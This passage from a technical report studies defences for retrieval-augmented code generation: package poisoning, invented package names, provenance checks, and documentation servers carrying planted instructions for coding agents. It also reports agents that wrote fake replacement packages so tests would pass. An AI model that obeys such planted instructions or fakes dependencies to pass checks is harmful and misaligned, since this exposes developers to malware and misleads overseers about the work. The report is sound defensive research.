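| `rsscraper` | Rust | 0.286 | 0.633 | 0.673 | 0.469 | 0.959 |
| `serde_json_safe` | Rust | 0.171 | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.390 | 0.512 |
| `uuid_safe` | JavaScript | 0.000 | 0.103 | 0.013 | 0.038 | 0.051 |

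Import rates depended on the combination of package name and model, so a team can't judge its own risk from a single published rate. GPT-4o-mini was seven times as likely as GPT-4o to import `matplotlib_safe`, but the two were about equally likely to import `pandas_v2`. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never imported `sckit-learn` but almost always imported `rsscraper`.

Some of the differences may be due to chance. The published rates imply only about 15 test requests for each `seaborn` name and 8 for `requstss`, so the 0.125 rate for `requstss` is a single success. *ImportSnare* concludes that misspelled names do worse because models correct them, but `sckit-learn` is also misspelled and reached 0.452 on GPT-4o-mini.

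The main test also gave the attacker favorable conditions. For `matplotlib_safe`, an average of 7.4 of the ten documents in the prompt were poisoned. In a separate test on DeepSeek-V3, the attack's success rate began to rise once the attacker had poisoned about 3% of the documents that mentioned matplotlib, or 0.01% of the knowledge base. The success rate of `sckit-learn` on GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.452 to between 0 and 0.129 when the system used a retriever other than the one the attacker had prepared for.

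Scanning the generated code is unlikely to reveal the attack. Bandit found no significant difference between code generated from poisoned and clean documentation, because the harmful code is in the package.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Bagmar and Saraf's agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, avoided obvious misspellings in 268 of 270 runs, but caught names with a missing separator, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core`, in only 217. Most of those failures came from Cursor, which caught 2 of 30. The test didn't include plausible new names such as `matplotlib_safe`, so current models may still be vulnerable to the names that worked well in *ImportSnare*.

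### Asking a language model to spot the attack

*ImportSnare* also tested a possible defence in which DeepSeek-V3 checked the retrieved documents, the complete prompt or the generated answer for harmful code or suspicious packages. The model detected only some of the attacks. It did poorly on the documents and better on complete prompts, which take a lot of computation to check because they contain all the retrieved text. Checking the answers took the least computation but was less accurate than checking the prompts.

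The test doesn't show how much clean documentation such a detector would reject. The detector also had only the text, which doesn't show that `matplotlib_safe` is new or unregistered. A registry lookup supplies this information, so it makes sense to run the lookup first and give the results to the model. *ImportSnare* did not test that combination.

### Allowlists and company registries

An allowlist, which permits only approved packages, would stop every planted name in *ImportSnare*'s test unless a reviewer had approved one by mistake. But *ImportSnare* argues that allowlists would entrench already dominant packages. Models favor these packages even without a list. When asked 100 times to complete an import of a machine-learning package, DeepSeek-V3 chose scikit-learn every time, and GPT-4o chose it 98 times.

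The objection is strong for a public coding assistant, whose list would affect millions of developers. A company with its own curated registry can reply that it already decides which packages its developers may install, and that its list needn't follow popularity. If the company approves a little-known package and adds the package's documentation to the knowledge base, models may use it more often. A public assistant could use a list of popular packages only to exempt them from review, and review the rest instead of banning them.

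Someone has to maintain the list of approved packages and answer requests for new ones quickly, or developers will work around the list. Approval should apply to particular versions, because a later release may be malicious even if it has a valid provenance attestation.

Agents need a way to report a blocked package. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, gave agents projects that required packages they couldn't obtain. With one setup tool, the agent wrote a fake replacement and got the tests to pass in all 16 runs. Adding a rule against this to the prompt lowered the rate to 15 of 24 runs. With a simpler tool that combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem, two models wrote no replacements in 16 runs. A message that gives the blocked package's name and a contact is therefore safer than an unexplained installation error.

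### False alarms on new, private and renamed packages

False alarms about private packages are the easiest to prevent. These packages are missing from the public registry by design, so the filter should look in the company's registry first. If it finds the name there, it should make sure that the installer can't download a package of the same name from a public registry.

New packages are harder to judge because a legitimate new project resembles an attacker's. Raj and Sahu expect their checker to flag legitimate new packages for months. The checker also flagged `haystack` because the project is now called `haystack-ai`. When a package has been renamed, it is usually better to update the name in the snippet than to drop the example.

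False alarms of this kind may be rare on ordinary code. In Hillah and colleagues' test, the rules based on age and author added no flags on 1,134 programs written for a standard benchmark. On 600 programs whose prompts asked for obscure or invented libraries, they added ten flags, all for `pyzenith` and one other package. A knowledge base full of recent research code would probably produce more false alarms.

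A waiting period blocks every package or release below a certain age, which gives others time to discover malware. None of these studies measured how much malware this would stop or how much useful code it would delay. A waiting period would slow down an attacker who plants documentation before publishing the package, because the new package would still be blocked at first. But a patient attacker could get around it by publishing a harmless-looking package early. Waiting also delays security fixes. A reasonable compromise is a long wait for new packages and a short one for new releases of established packages, with exceptions for urgent fixes.

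The studies didn't time registry lookups either, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The programs in Hillah and colleagues' test imported 2.5 to 3 outside packages on average. Churilov sent each registry at most one request per second, and none of the 14,821 requests hit a rate limit or server error. At that pace, checking five snippets with no stored results would take roughly 12 to 15 seconds. Parallel requests would shorten this, and common packages would rarely need a new lookup if the system kept results for 24 hours, as Raj and Sahu suggest.

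### Names the model invents

A model can also recommend a package that appears nowhere in the retrieved text and doesn't exist. An attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can register packages under those names and wait for developers to install them. This attack became known as slopsquatting in 2025 (Andrew Nesbitt's blog post *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, 2025). A check on the retrieved snippets can't find such names, so the same registry check must run again on the generated code.

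The first large study, by Spracklen and colleagues, tested 16 models on 576,000 pieces of code. As Churilov summarizes it, invented names made up 5.2% of package mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, with 205,474 different names in total. Churilov repeated the test in April 2026 with five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Invented names made up 3.6 to 5.0% of package mentions, and 2.2 to 3.4% of answers contained at least one. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

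How often models invent package names depends heavily on the request. Hillah and colleagues found no invented names in the 1,134 benchmark programs, whose tasks mostly call for well-known libraries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 4.1% in Churilov's study and zero on this benchmark. When the prompts asked for obscure or invented libraries, 244 of 600 programs imported a package that didn't exist.

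There is less evidence on agents that can look things up. TrendAI's *slopsquatting when ai agents hallucinate malicious packages* reports that, across 100 tasks, agents with web search and step-by-step reasoning invented about half as many package names as models without them. But searching the web is not the same as checking a package registry. Raj and Sahu's system did query PyPI and retried whenever it found a suspicious name, which raised the share of answers with no flagged names from 62% to 76%. They used two older Llama models, and about a third of their 300 requests were designed to provoke invented names, so current agents should do better on ordinary work.

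Package names invented by models can also end up in documentation. According to Aikido's *slopsquatting ai package hallucination attacks*, models kept recommending a nonexistent package called `huggingface-cli`. A researcher registered an empty package under that name, and developers downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months. Alibaba had copied the install command into a public README, where a retriever could find it and pass it to other models.

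An attacker can also make a model invent package names using text that doesn't name any package. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes attackers adding such text to the files that give coding agents their project rules. Checking the package names in a file can't detect injected text that contains none.

The check on generated code has to finish before anything is installed, because a package can run code during installation. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, agents installed a misspelled package in 91 runs and reported the problem afterwards in 68 of them, when malicious code would already have run. A team that runs its own model can act earlier, using the method in *PackMonitor* (2026) to prevent invented names while the model is writing. That method does not block a name that an attacker has already registered, so the checks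 on age, ownership and malware reports remain necessary.

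## Preferring official documentation and signed sources

A registry lookup shows who published a package. A filter can similarly consider who published a snippet, and prefer code from a library's own documentation or repository to code from a forum. This takes very little computation and applies to every type of weakness, including those that analyzers have no rule for. But it helps only if the preferred sources are safer, and there is little evidence on whether official documentation is.

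### Origin, integrity and safety

Source checks can establish a snippet's origin (the person or organization it comes from) and its integrity (whether anyone has changed it since it left them). People can easily mistake this for proof that the snippet is safe, but safety depends on what the code does.

A publisher signs a file by computing its hash and combining the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the private key's holder signed exactly this file. If a web framework's signed documentation included the log-download function with `trim()`, the signature would be valid, but a visitor could still read `/etc/passwd`. A version with a proper folder check would be safe even if it came from an anonymous forum answer.

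Most documentation has weaker guarantees than a signature. An HTTPS connection shows that a page came from the server for that domain and that nobody altered it on the way. It doesn't show who wrote the page, and many documentation sites accept contributions from the public. A Git commit ID is a hash that covers every file in a repository at one moment, so the same ID always gives the same text, but the ID alone doesn't show who made the commit.

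### Building the preference

The first component is a list of approved domains and repositories. Each entry should include the exact host. On shared platforms, it should also include the account and project, because anyone can open a site under a hosting company's domain. Registries link to each package's homepage and repository, but the package's publisher supplies those links, so a person should confirm them before adding them to the list.

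For repositories, the system should also pin a commit by recording its ID and always fetching that version. The filter should accept a pinned commit only if it belongs to a branch or release of the official repository, because GitHub lets people fetch a commit through a project's address even if the commit exists only in someone else's copy of the project. Attackers used this in May 2026 against TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. According to TanStack's own account, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*, the malicious packages loaded their payload from an address that began with `github:tanstack/router`, although the commit was in the attacker's copy.

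If a package has a signature or provenance attestation, the filter should check that the signer and source repository are the expected ones. A valid signature alone is weak evidence of safety, since attackers can sign packages too. For example, an attacker who publishes `matplotlib_safe` could give it a valid attestation that points to their own repository.

The system can then use the source as a hard filter, which admits only approved sources, or as a ranking bonus. A simple scoring rule adds the bonus to the similarity between the snippet and the request:

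- 0.15 for an approved source that passes a commit or signature check
- 0.05 for an approved source without such a check, such as an ordinary web page
- 0 for everything else

Snippets with a similarity below 0.60 or a finding that always blocks are excluded before the bonus applies. The invented scores below show how this works for the log-download request when the prompt has room for three snippets.

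| Snippet | Similarity | Bonus | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official guide to serving files, from a pinned commit | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.93 | First |
| Forum answer with a log-download function | 0.86 | 0 | 0.86 | Second |
| Blog post on file downloads | 0.68 | 0 | 0.68 | Third |
| Official page on log settings, from a pinned commit | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.70 | Out, below the minimum |

The official guide ranks above the forum answer, even though the forum answer is the closer match. Without the minimum, the page about log settings in the last row would take third place from a more relevant blog post just because the page is official.

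The right score bonus for official and signed sources depends on the retriever, because embedding models produce similarity scores in different ranges. A team can replay past requests with several bonus values and keep the largest one at which the generated code still passes the project's tests.

A bonus mainly reduces accidental flaws. An attacker who can guess the request may write a snippet with a similarity of 0.95, which would outrank the official guide in this example. A hard filter would exclude that snippet but also every legitimate community example. One compromise is to apply the hard filter to install commands, downloaded scripts and instructions addressed to an agent, and the bonus to ordinary code.

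### What attestations cover

A provenance attestation records which source and build process produced a file. It also contains the file's hash, so it applies only to that exact file. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework sets requirements for these records and the systems that produce them. Build Level 2 requires a hosted build platform and provenance that users can authenticate (SLSA, 2026). Build Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build cannot tamper with another build's cache or access the key that signs the provenance.

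Level 2 already stops one common attack, in which an impostor copies a package's name, because the impostor can't produce provenance from the genuine project's repository. More generally, SLSA is meant to reveal code changed after it left the repository, packages from an unexpected build platform, and attacks on the platform itself, but these checks don't catch a maintainer's mistakes.

The current version of the SLSA specification adds a Source Track for repositories. The track's attestations record how a commit was created, including whether the project required a review and which identities took part. A user could accept only code that someone other than its writer had reviewed, but a reviewer can overlook a missing permission check as easily as the writer did.

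These schemes cover documentation only indirectly. A package's attestation covers the package's contents, including any README or code comments. A Source Track attestation covers any documentation folder in the project's repository. Neither covers the project's website, which may be built from another version or include text from elsewhere. A publisher could sign each web page's hash in the same way, but a retriever can't count on it. For now, the practical way to get documentation with a verifiable history is to read it from the repository.

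### How malicious packages got valid attestations

On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages to npm, in a campaign known as Mini Shai-Hulud. The malware stole credentials and spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. Several reports described the packages as carrying valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations. According to SLSA, the attestations were valid, but npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and the build platform lacked the isolation that Level 3 requires.

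The attack began with a proposed change to TanStack's code. An automated job that measured package sizes built the proposed code with the main repository's privileges, before anyone had approved it. The attacker's code used those privileges to put altered files into a cache that the release job would later reuse. Two minutes after the cache was saved, the attacker removed the malicious code from the proposal and closed it.

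Almost eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix. The release job started, loaded the altered files and ran the attacker's code. That code searched the job's memory for a short-lived token that identified the job to npm, then used it to publish packages directly. The tests failed, so the job skipped its own publishing step, but the attacker's code was already publishing the malicious versions. The security company Rapid7 notes that the attacker never had to modify the publishing workflow.

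The attestations named the correct repository, workflow and branch because the packages came from that workflow, but nobody at TanStack had written or approved the code. A filter that checked for the expected builder and repository would have accepted the packages.

Other checks could have caught the attack. Both release runs failed, so an alert for packages published by failed runs would have revealed it within minutes, although standard SLSA tools don't check for this. If the builds were reproducible, an independent rebuild from the same source would have produced different packages. Waiting a day before accepting new versions would also have kept the malicious ones out, since an outside researcher reported them about half an hour after the first upload. But TanStack considers itself lucky that the payload broke the tests, and one that didn't could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

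A filter can still use an attestation to award the ranking bonus. It should never skip a scan because of one.

### Unsafe instructions on official sites

In August 2026, the press reported a study of llms.txt files, which websites use to describe their content and installation steps to AI agents. The researchers, identified as Pandex in Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*, scanned 6,214 domains of defence contractors, Fortune 500 organizations and large technology companies. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, files on 120 sites, about 2% of the domains, named packages or web addresses that nobody had registered. The reports give the total number of such references as either 227 or 237.

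The researchers registered some of the unclaimed names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when run. Within an hour they received a response from inside a Fortune 500 company's network, and a few dozen more followed. In a separate test, they asked agents to build a project using all of a vendor's documentation. Tom's Hardware reports that GPT-5 Luna and Sol ran the test package at least 90% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort ran it 30% of the time.

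At least one attacker had found the same gap. *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026), an article in the Russian magazine Хакер, describes a file in which Clerk, a login system provider, told agents to run `npx clerk-next-fix-auth-protection`. No npm package had that name until a stranger registered it and published malware there. Clerk replied that the command was harmless for agents that had already installed the program of that name from Clerk's plugin. Anyone else who ran the command could download the malware.

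Clerk's instruction came from a genuine source, and the attacker didn't need to change it. A preference for official sources would have ranked it first. Official pages therefore need the same repeated package checks as any other text.

The llms.txt study counted broken references, not insecure code examples, so it doesn't estimate how often official sample code contains flaws such as path traversal. It also has no comparison group, and community pages may well contain a larger share of dead package names.

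### Documentation servers for coding agents

Many agents get documentation from a server that collects it for thousands of libraries. Such a server can make community text appear official. Context7, one of the most popular, has about 50,000 stars on GitHub and more than 8 million npm downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*. Backslash Security quotes Context7's disclaimer that its projects are community-contributed.

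Context7 let library maintainers add instructions for AI tools and passed them on unfiltered. According to *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), when an agent made a routine request for documentation, planted instructions could make it send credentials to an attacker and delete files on the developer's machine. The company behind Context7 released a fix in February 2026.

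LAP Blog's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* describes a March 2026 test of another server, Context Hub. Contributors label their own documents as official, and nothing verifies the label. The test served two poisoned guides from a local copy, one for Stripe and one for Plaid, a service that connects to bank accounts. Each guide required a nonexistent package and included an instruction for the agent to add it to `CLAUDE.md`, a file of project rules that the agent reads in later sessions. The test ran each Claude model 80 times.

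| Model | Added the fake package to the project | Added it to the project's rules | Warned the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 80 of 80 | 71 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Sonnet | 35 of 80 | 46 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Opus | 0 of 80 | 15 of 80 | 39 of 80 |

Opus never added the package to the code or the requirements file, but in 15 runs it recorded the package as a project dependency, where a later session could pick it up. Some Sonnet runs warned about the package but added it anyway. The system prompt told the agents to follow the setup steps in the documentation, which helped the attack. The author develops a competing tool, but the detailed results include failed attacks.

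The approved list should contain the original publisher of each document, not the server that delivers it. The filter should use a document's address and commit to determine whether it is official, and ignore any label in the text or metadata. If the server doesn't provide a document's origin, the document should get no bonus.

### Stack Overflow and ranking by security

There is more evidence about community code. *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security* (Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags, 2021) used a dataset of 10,556 Java encryption examples from Stack Overflow, of which 7,195 (68%) were insecure. The insecure share is probably much lower for code that doesn't involve encryption.

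Popularity doesn't help identify secure examples. Fischer and colleagues cite earlier work in which insecure posts tended to have more views and higher scores, and often came from users with a high reputation. Fischer and Grossklags later concluded in *Nudging Software Developers Toward Secure Code* (2022) that the site's quality indicators were misleading about security. A filter that favored highly voted posts could therefore make the results worse.

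Search engines also returned insecure code. Fischer and colleagues collected 274 different queries from 192 developers looking up how to encrypt data in Java. They estimated a 54% chance that the first page of Google results would include an insecure Stack Overflow page, and at least a 22.8% chance that one of the top three results would be insecure. The top three received 79% of all clicks.

They then changed the ranking to give insecure pages the lowest possible boost, -1, and pages that showed a complete secure solution the highest, +1. Pages with secure but incomplete code got only +0.1. Such code might encrypt text correctly but not show how to create the key, so the developer would have to search again and might find an insecure answer. After the change, the chance of an insecure page appearing in the top three was close to zero.

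In a second study, 218 developers wrote code for three encryption tasks, using either the original or the new ranking. Insecure pages made up 68.8% of the labelled results under the original ranking and 17.3% under the new one. Among developers who searched more than the median, those with the new ranking solved an average of 1.9 tasks securely, compared with about 1.6 for those with the original. Among those who searched less, the ranking made almost no difference.

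The benefit is smaller than the abstract suggests. Across all participants, the new ranking had no significant effect on security. The group that used it also produced slightly less working code, which Fischer and colleagues attribute to a larger number of participants in that group who hardly searched. Developers chose how much to search, so those who searched a lot may have differed in other ways. The effect might be stronger for a code generator, which can't skip the retrieved results as some participants did, but the study did not test models.

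The study also tested ranking by known security rather than official status. Java's and Android's official sites received 36% of the clicks, but only the Stack Overflow pages had security labels. The study therefore supports ranking scanned and reviewed examples higher, whoever wrote them. A forum answer that a team has reviewed and found secure deserves a larger ranking bonus than an official page nobody has checked.

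### What the preference costs

A hard filter that allowed only official documentation and signed sources would hurt small libraries most. Many have only a short README, and the best example of how to use them may be in someone else's project. Context Hub had published just over 1,000 documents by March 2026, far fewer than the number of packages on PyPI. Developers use only a small fraction of those packages, but the filter would still leave many requests without an example. Complete secure examples were rare even on Stack Overflow, where Fischer and colleagues found only 11 pages whose top answer safely showed the whole process of creating an encryption key.

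Official pages also go out of date. The dead references in the llms.txt study included renamed packages, expired domains and abandoned hosting addresses, all of which an attacker could claim. Pinning a commit makes this worse because the system keeps the old text after the maintainers correct it. A scheduled job can compare each pinned commit with the latest release and scan the new version before replacing the old one.

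Finally, the preference concentrates trust in a few publishers. In the TanStack attack, one badly configured job affected 42 packages within six minutes. Seven people had publishing rights, so an attacker could have targeted any of their accounts instead. If every code generator gave the same sources a ranking bonus, code from one compromised source would rank highly for every generator's users. The system therefore needs a way to remove a publisher's bonus immediately.

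### Community discussions as advice

Forum discussions often explain what is wrong with a popular piece of code, which official documentation does not. SOSecure, the system Mukherjee and Hellendoorn (2026) present in *Inference-Time Safety for Code LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Revision*, uses these explanations without offering the code as an example to copy. After the model writes its code, SOSecure retrieves five Stack Overflow answers, with their comments, that discuss similar code and mention security. The model receives these as advice and either revises its code or leaves it unchanged.

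In one example, GPT-4 wrote a web application that passed a command to the system shell with `shell=True`. SOSecure found a comment warning that this setting allows command injection, and GPT-4 rewrote the call. SOSecure searches with BM25, the word-matching retriever that did poorly in Lin and colleagues' test at finding functions from a description. BM25 suits this task better because the query is code and many warnings concern an exact name, such as `pickle.loads`.

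Mukherjee and Hellendoorn tested SOSecure on code that CodeQL or Bandit had flagged. The table shows the share of flagged flaws that the tools no longer found after GPT-4 processed the code.

| Test set | No security guidance | Name of the weakness | Community discussions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALLM, Python | 49.1% | 58.5% | 71.7% |
| LLMSecEval, Python | 56.5% | 69.6% | 91.3% |
| LLMSecEval, C | 53.3% | 60.0% | 73.3% |
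| LMSys, Python from real chats | 37.5% | 45.8% | 96.7% |

GPT-4 fixed 41.2% when asked to revise the LMSys code for security without any retrieved discussions, so most of the gain came from the retrieved text. The tools found no new flaws in the revised code. The LMSys set had 240 samples, but the LLMSecEval percentages correspond to only about 23 Python and 15 C samples.

The same analyzers selected the flawed code and checked the repairs, which probably makes the results look better than they are. Many Stack Overflow warnings concern the same patterns as the analyzers' rules, and code can stop matching a rule without becoming safe. In the example above, the task was to run any command a visitor sends. Code without `shell=True` no longer matches the rule, but if it still does the task, it lets a visitor choose which program to run. The measurements also don't show whether the revised code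 still worked. Newer models may need the advice less than GPT-4 did.

When a model uses a discussion as advice, even an insecure answer can be useful if the comments explain the mistake. Given the same answer in an ordinary prompt, the model may copy the code along with its flaw. The model also starts from its own code when it uses the discussion as advice, so a bad discussion has less influence on the overall design. The method can't replace examples, however, because a security warning doesn't show the model how to call an unfamiliar library.

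An attacker could also plant a comment that recommends a malicious package as the secure alternative, and SOSecure accepts an answer if it or one of its comments has a single upvote. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn did not test this attack. A team could reduce the risk by turning discussions into short rules before adding them to the knowledge base, such as "pass arguments as a list and don't use `shell=True`", and having a person approve each one. The original comments would then never reach the model, and the output scan and package checks would still run on the revised code.

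## Counting false alarms, lost examples and delay

A filter's precision falls when bad snippets are rare. In a real knowledge base, perhaps one snippet in a hundred is poisoned, or far fewer, so even a fairly accurate filter will raise mostly false alarms. A false alarm can remove a useful example from the model's context, and checking snippets at query time makes the developer wait.

### What the detector's accuracy means at a realistic base rate

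Lin and colleagues' judge had a recall of 0.72 and a precision of 0.86 on C functions, half of which were vulnerable. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.12.

Gadey and colleagues' knowledge base held 12,053 clean entries and 85 poisoned ones. Nobody has run Lin and colleagues' judge on it, so the following numbers are estimates from published accuracy figures. The judge would catch about 61 of the poisoned entries (0.72 × 85), miss 24, and wrongly flag about 1,413 clean entries (0.1172 × 12,053). Only 61 of its 1,474 flags, or about 4%, would be correct.

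Using the judge's accuracy for each programming language makes the result slightly worse. Most of the poisoned entries are in Java, where the false positive rate was 0.19, and the clean entries are a mix of C, C++, Java and Python. The judge would then catch about 64 poisoned entries and flag about 1,720 clean ones, so 3.6% of its flags would be right.

Even these figures are probably optimistic, because the judge had a description of the flaw it was looking for. Claude Opus 4.8 had no such description in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test, where its recall was 71% and its false positive rate was 55%. At those rates, it would flag more than half of the knowledge base, and fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

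Higher recall hardly helps, because there are only 85 poisoned entries to find. At a recall of 0.72, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.5% for half of the flags to be right. *STELP* (2026), which presents a tool for running generated code safely, reports that the tool blocked every malicious sample in one benchmark and allowed 98.1% of the harmless ones. At those rates, 73% of its flags on this knowledge base would still be false alarms. On the same benchmark, Meta's static analyzer CodeShield blocked 68% of the malicious samples and wrongly blocked 7% of the harmless ones. If it performed the same way on this knowledge base, about 94% of its flags would be false alarms.

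At query time, the same false positive rate affects a large share of requests. If the system retrieves three clean snippets and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that the judge passes all three is 0.883 × 0.883 × 0.883, or 0.69, so it would wrongly flag at least one in 31% of requests. With the false positive rate for Java, this rises to 47%.

However, poisoned snippets can make up a larger share of what reaches the prompt than of the knowledge base. Gadey and colleagues also ran 50 tasks that the attacker had not anticipated, and poisoned snippets still appeared among the top three results for eight of them. At least 5% of the retrieved snippets were therefore poisoned, compared with 0.7% of the knowledge base. At 5%, about a quarter of the judge's flags would be right. The tasks covered the same types of weakness as the attack, so the poisoned share would probably be lower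 in everyday use. A team should estimate the base rate from its prompt logs, not just from its knowledge base.

### Adding a second check

A second check can review only the snippets that the first one flagged, and the filter then blocks a snippet only if both checks flag it. The table gives calculated figures for several versions of this setup, all applied to the same knowledge base.

| Second check | Poisoned entries blocked, of 85 | Clean entries blocked, of 12,053 | Blocks that are right | Requests that lose a clean snippet, of three |
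|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 1,413 | 4% | 31% |
| Equally accurate, independent errors | 44 | 166 | 21% | 4% |
| Equally accurate, errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 53 | 789 | 6% | 18% |
| Equally accurate, identical errors | 61 | 1,413 | 4% | 31% |
| Review that keeps 98% of real alerts and removes 77.6% of false ones | 60 | 316 | 16% | 8% |

If the two checks make independent errors, the second removes almost nine tenths of the false alarms but lets through 17 more poisoned entries. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 (0 means independent and 1 means identical), more than half of the false alarms remain. The last row uses the rates that Wang and colleagues measured when language models reviewed CodeQL alerts. Its result looks best in the table, but it depends on the method working as well on another detector's flags.

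In practice, a scanner's errors tend to cluster by type of weakness. *Poison with Style* (2026) used CodeShield to scan code from models that an attacker had poisoned during training. CodeShield detected 75% of the code vulnerable to command injection, but none of the code vulnerable through improper input validation, path traversal or cross-site scripting. If a filter rejected code only when CodeShield confirmed the first check's flag, it would admit all of the path traversals, however good the first check was. A second check should therefore overrule the first only for types of weakness that the second can detect.

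Errors can also cluster within a request. The three snippets retrieved for a log-download function probably all open files, so a detector that flags file access may reject all three. If the judge's errors were independent, it would reject three clean snippets together in about 0.2% of requests. If it always gave all three the same verdict, it would reject them together in 12% of requests. The average number of lost snippets would be the same, but many more developers would get code written without any example.

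### What a lost example costs

*What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much retrieved examples help. Four models attempted 1,427 tasks from real Python repositories, and a task counted as solved if the code passed its tests on the first attempt. Each prompt contained five snippets from the same project, random snippets or none.

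| Model | Dense retriever | BM25 | Random snippets | No snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.6% | 25.2% | 16.2% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 36.8% | 26.7% | 16.8% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.7% | 18.6% | 12.8% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 23.4% | 20.1% | 13.3% | 12.9% |

Good examples roughly doubled the number of working solutions, while random ones barely helped. A filter that replaces a rejected snippet with an irrelevant one therefore loses almost all of the benefit. But on LeetCode puzzles, which don't depend on a project's own code, retrieved solutions to similar puzzles did not help, so false alarms do little harm on such tasks.

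The most useful snippets showed which helper functions to call and what output to produce. The dense retrievers found 52% to 67% of the relevant unit tests, while BM25 found only 2.4%. When Li and colleagues added one test and the necessary names to BM25's results, Qwen2.5-32B's success rate on a subset of the tasks rose from 22.2% to 28.7%. This is a reason to be careful with rules that flag test code. Bandit, for example, checks for `assert` statements, which many Python tests consist of, so a filter that blocked every snippet Bandit flagged would remove some of the most valuable examples.

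For unfamiliar libraries, the loss can be larger. In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 1,670 tasks that it had failed in three attempts without help. Usage examples alone raised its success rate to 67.2%, and the function's signature (its name and parameters) alone raised it to 43.0%. A filter that rejects a documentation example can therefore often keep much of the benefit by passing on a verified signature, which contains no code to copy.

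Removing one snippet of several usually does less harm. In *Repository-Level Solidity Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), results for smart contracts were best with two or three retrieved examples and declined with four. In Lin and colleagues' poisoning test, going from one example to three raised the output's average similarity to the reference solution only from 0.72 to 0.73. But the top result in that test was often a near-perfect answer, so losing it would have mattered much more than losing the other two.

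If each snippet contributes equally, a false positive rate of 12% would remove about 12% of the benefit of retrieval. For Qwen2.5-32B, that is 2.5 percentage points, or one fewer working solution in every 40 tasks. The loss would be greater if the model needed several snippets together, such as a helper function from one and a test from another, and smaller for a coding agent that can search for a replacement. The models in these tests are small or old by current standards, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a frontier model would lose.

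### Time for an ingestion scan

Several studies timed analyzers on whole projects. *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go* (2026) gives median times for Go projects, and *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) does so for C and C++. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* lists times for individual projects. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) compares the analyzer Snyk Code with AI agents on 20 applications, in a benchmark that carries Snyk's name.

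| Tool | Time per project | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 219 s, of which 144 s is setup | *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go* |
| CodeQL | 187–208 s | *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* |
| Semgrep | About 30–100 s, depending on the age of the code | *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* |
| SonarQube | 30–40 s | *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* |
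| Gosec | 29 s | *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go* |
| Snyk Code | 14–27 s | *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* |
| GPT-4.1 | 4–13 s | *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* |
| AI security agents | 7–53 min on average | *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* |

The projects and machines differed, so small differences between rows mean little. Semgrep used only about 5 seconds of processor time per project, and *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* attributes the changes in Semgrep's total time mainly to the test machines and caching. Semgrep reported success on every run, although 79% of the runs had parsing errors or timeouts. A scan that finishes on time may have skipped part of the code, so the filter should check for these errors and timeouts before it records the code as passing.

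CodeQL would take about 12 hours on one machine to scan a knowledge base built from 200 repositories, at 219 seconds per repository. The agents would take between 1 and 7.5 days. A language-model judge that took 5 seconds per entry would need 17 hours for all 12,138 entries, or less than two hours if it processed ten at a time. These delays are tolerable because the full scan runs only once, and later scans cover only new or changed files.

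Human review is the harder limit. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each of the judge's 1,474 flags, reviewing them all would take 123 hours, or about three working weeks. With the independent second check from the table above, it would take about 18 hours.

A slow scan can take less time overall, including review, if it produces fewer false alarms. In the Snyk benchmark, Snyk Code needed 5 seconds per vulnerability found but reported 4.8 findings per vulnerability, while Claude Code reported 1.2 to 1.3. If each finding takes five minutes to review, a reviewer would spend about 24 minutes per vulnerability with Snyk Code and 6 or 7 with Claude Code. Codex Security, another agent, was slow and also produced 4.8 to 7.9 findings per vulnerability, so using an agent doesn't guarantee less review. Each configuration ran only once per application.

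### Time for a query-time scan

Developers notice delays of a few seconds, so checks at query time must be much faster than that. In the table, we assume that the system checks three snippets in parallel.

| Check | Added time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stored results of earlier scans | A few milliseconds | Estimate |
| CodeShield | Mostly under 0.07 s, sometimes over 0.3 s | Measured on generated code |
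| PromptGuard 2, for planted instructions | 0.02 or 0.09 s, depending on model size | Measured on a data-center GPU with 512 tokens |
| Package registry, no stored result | About 1 s in parallel, 8–9 s one after another | Estimate |
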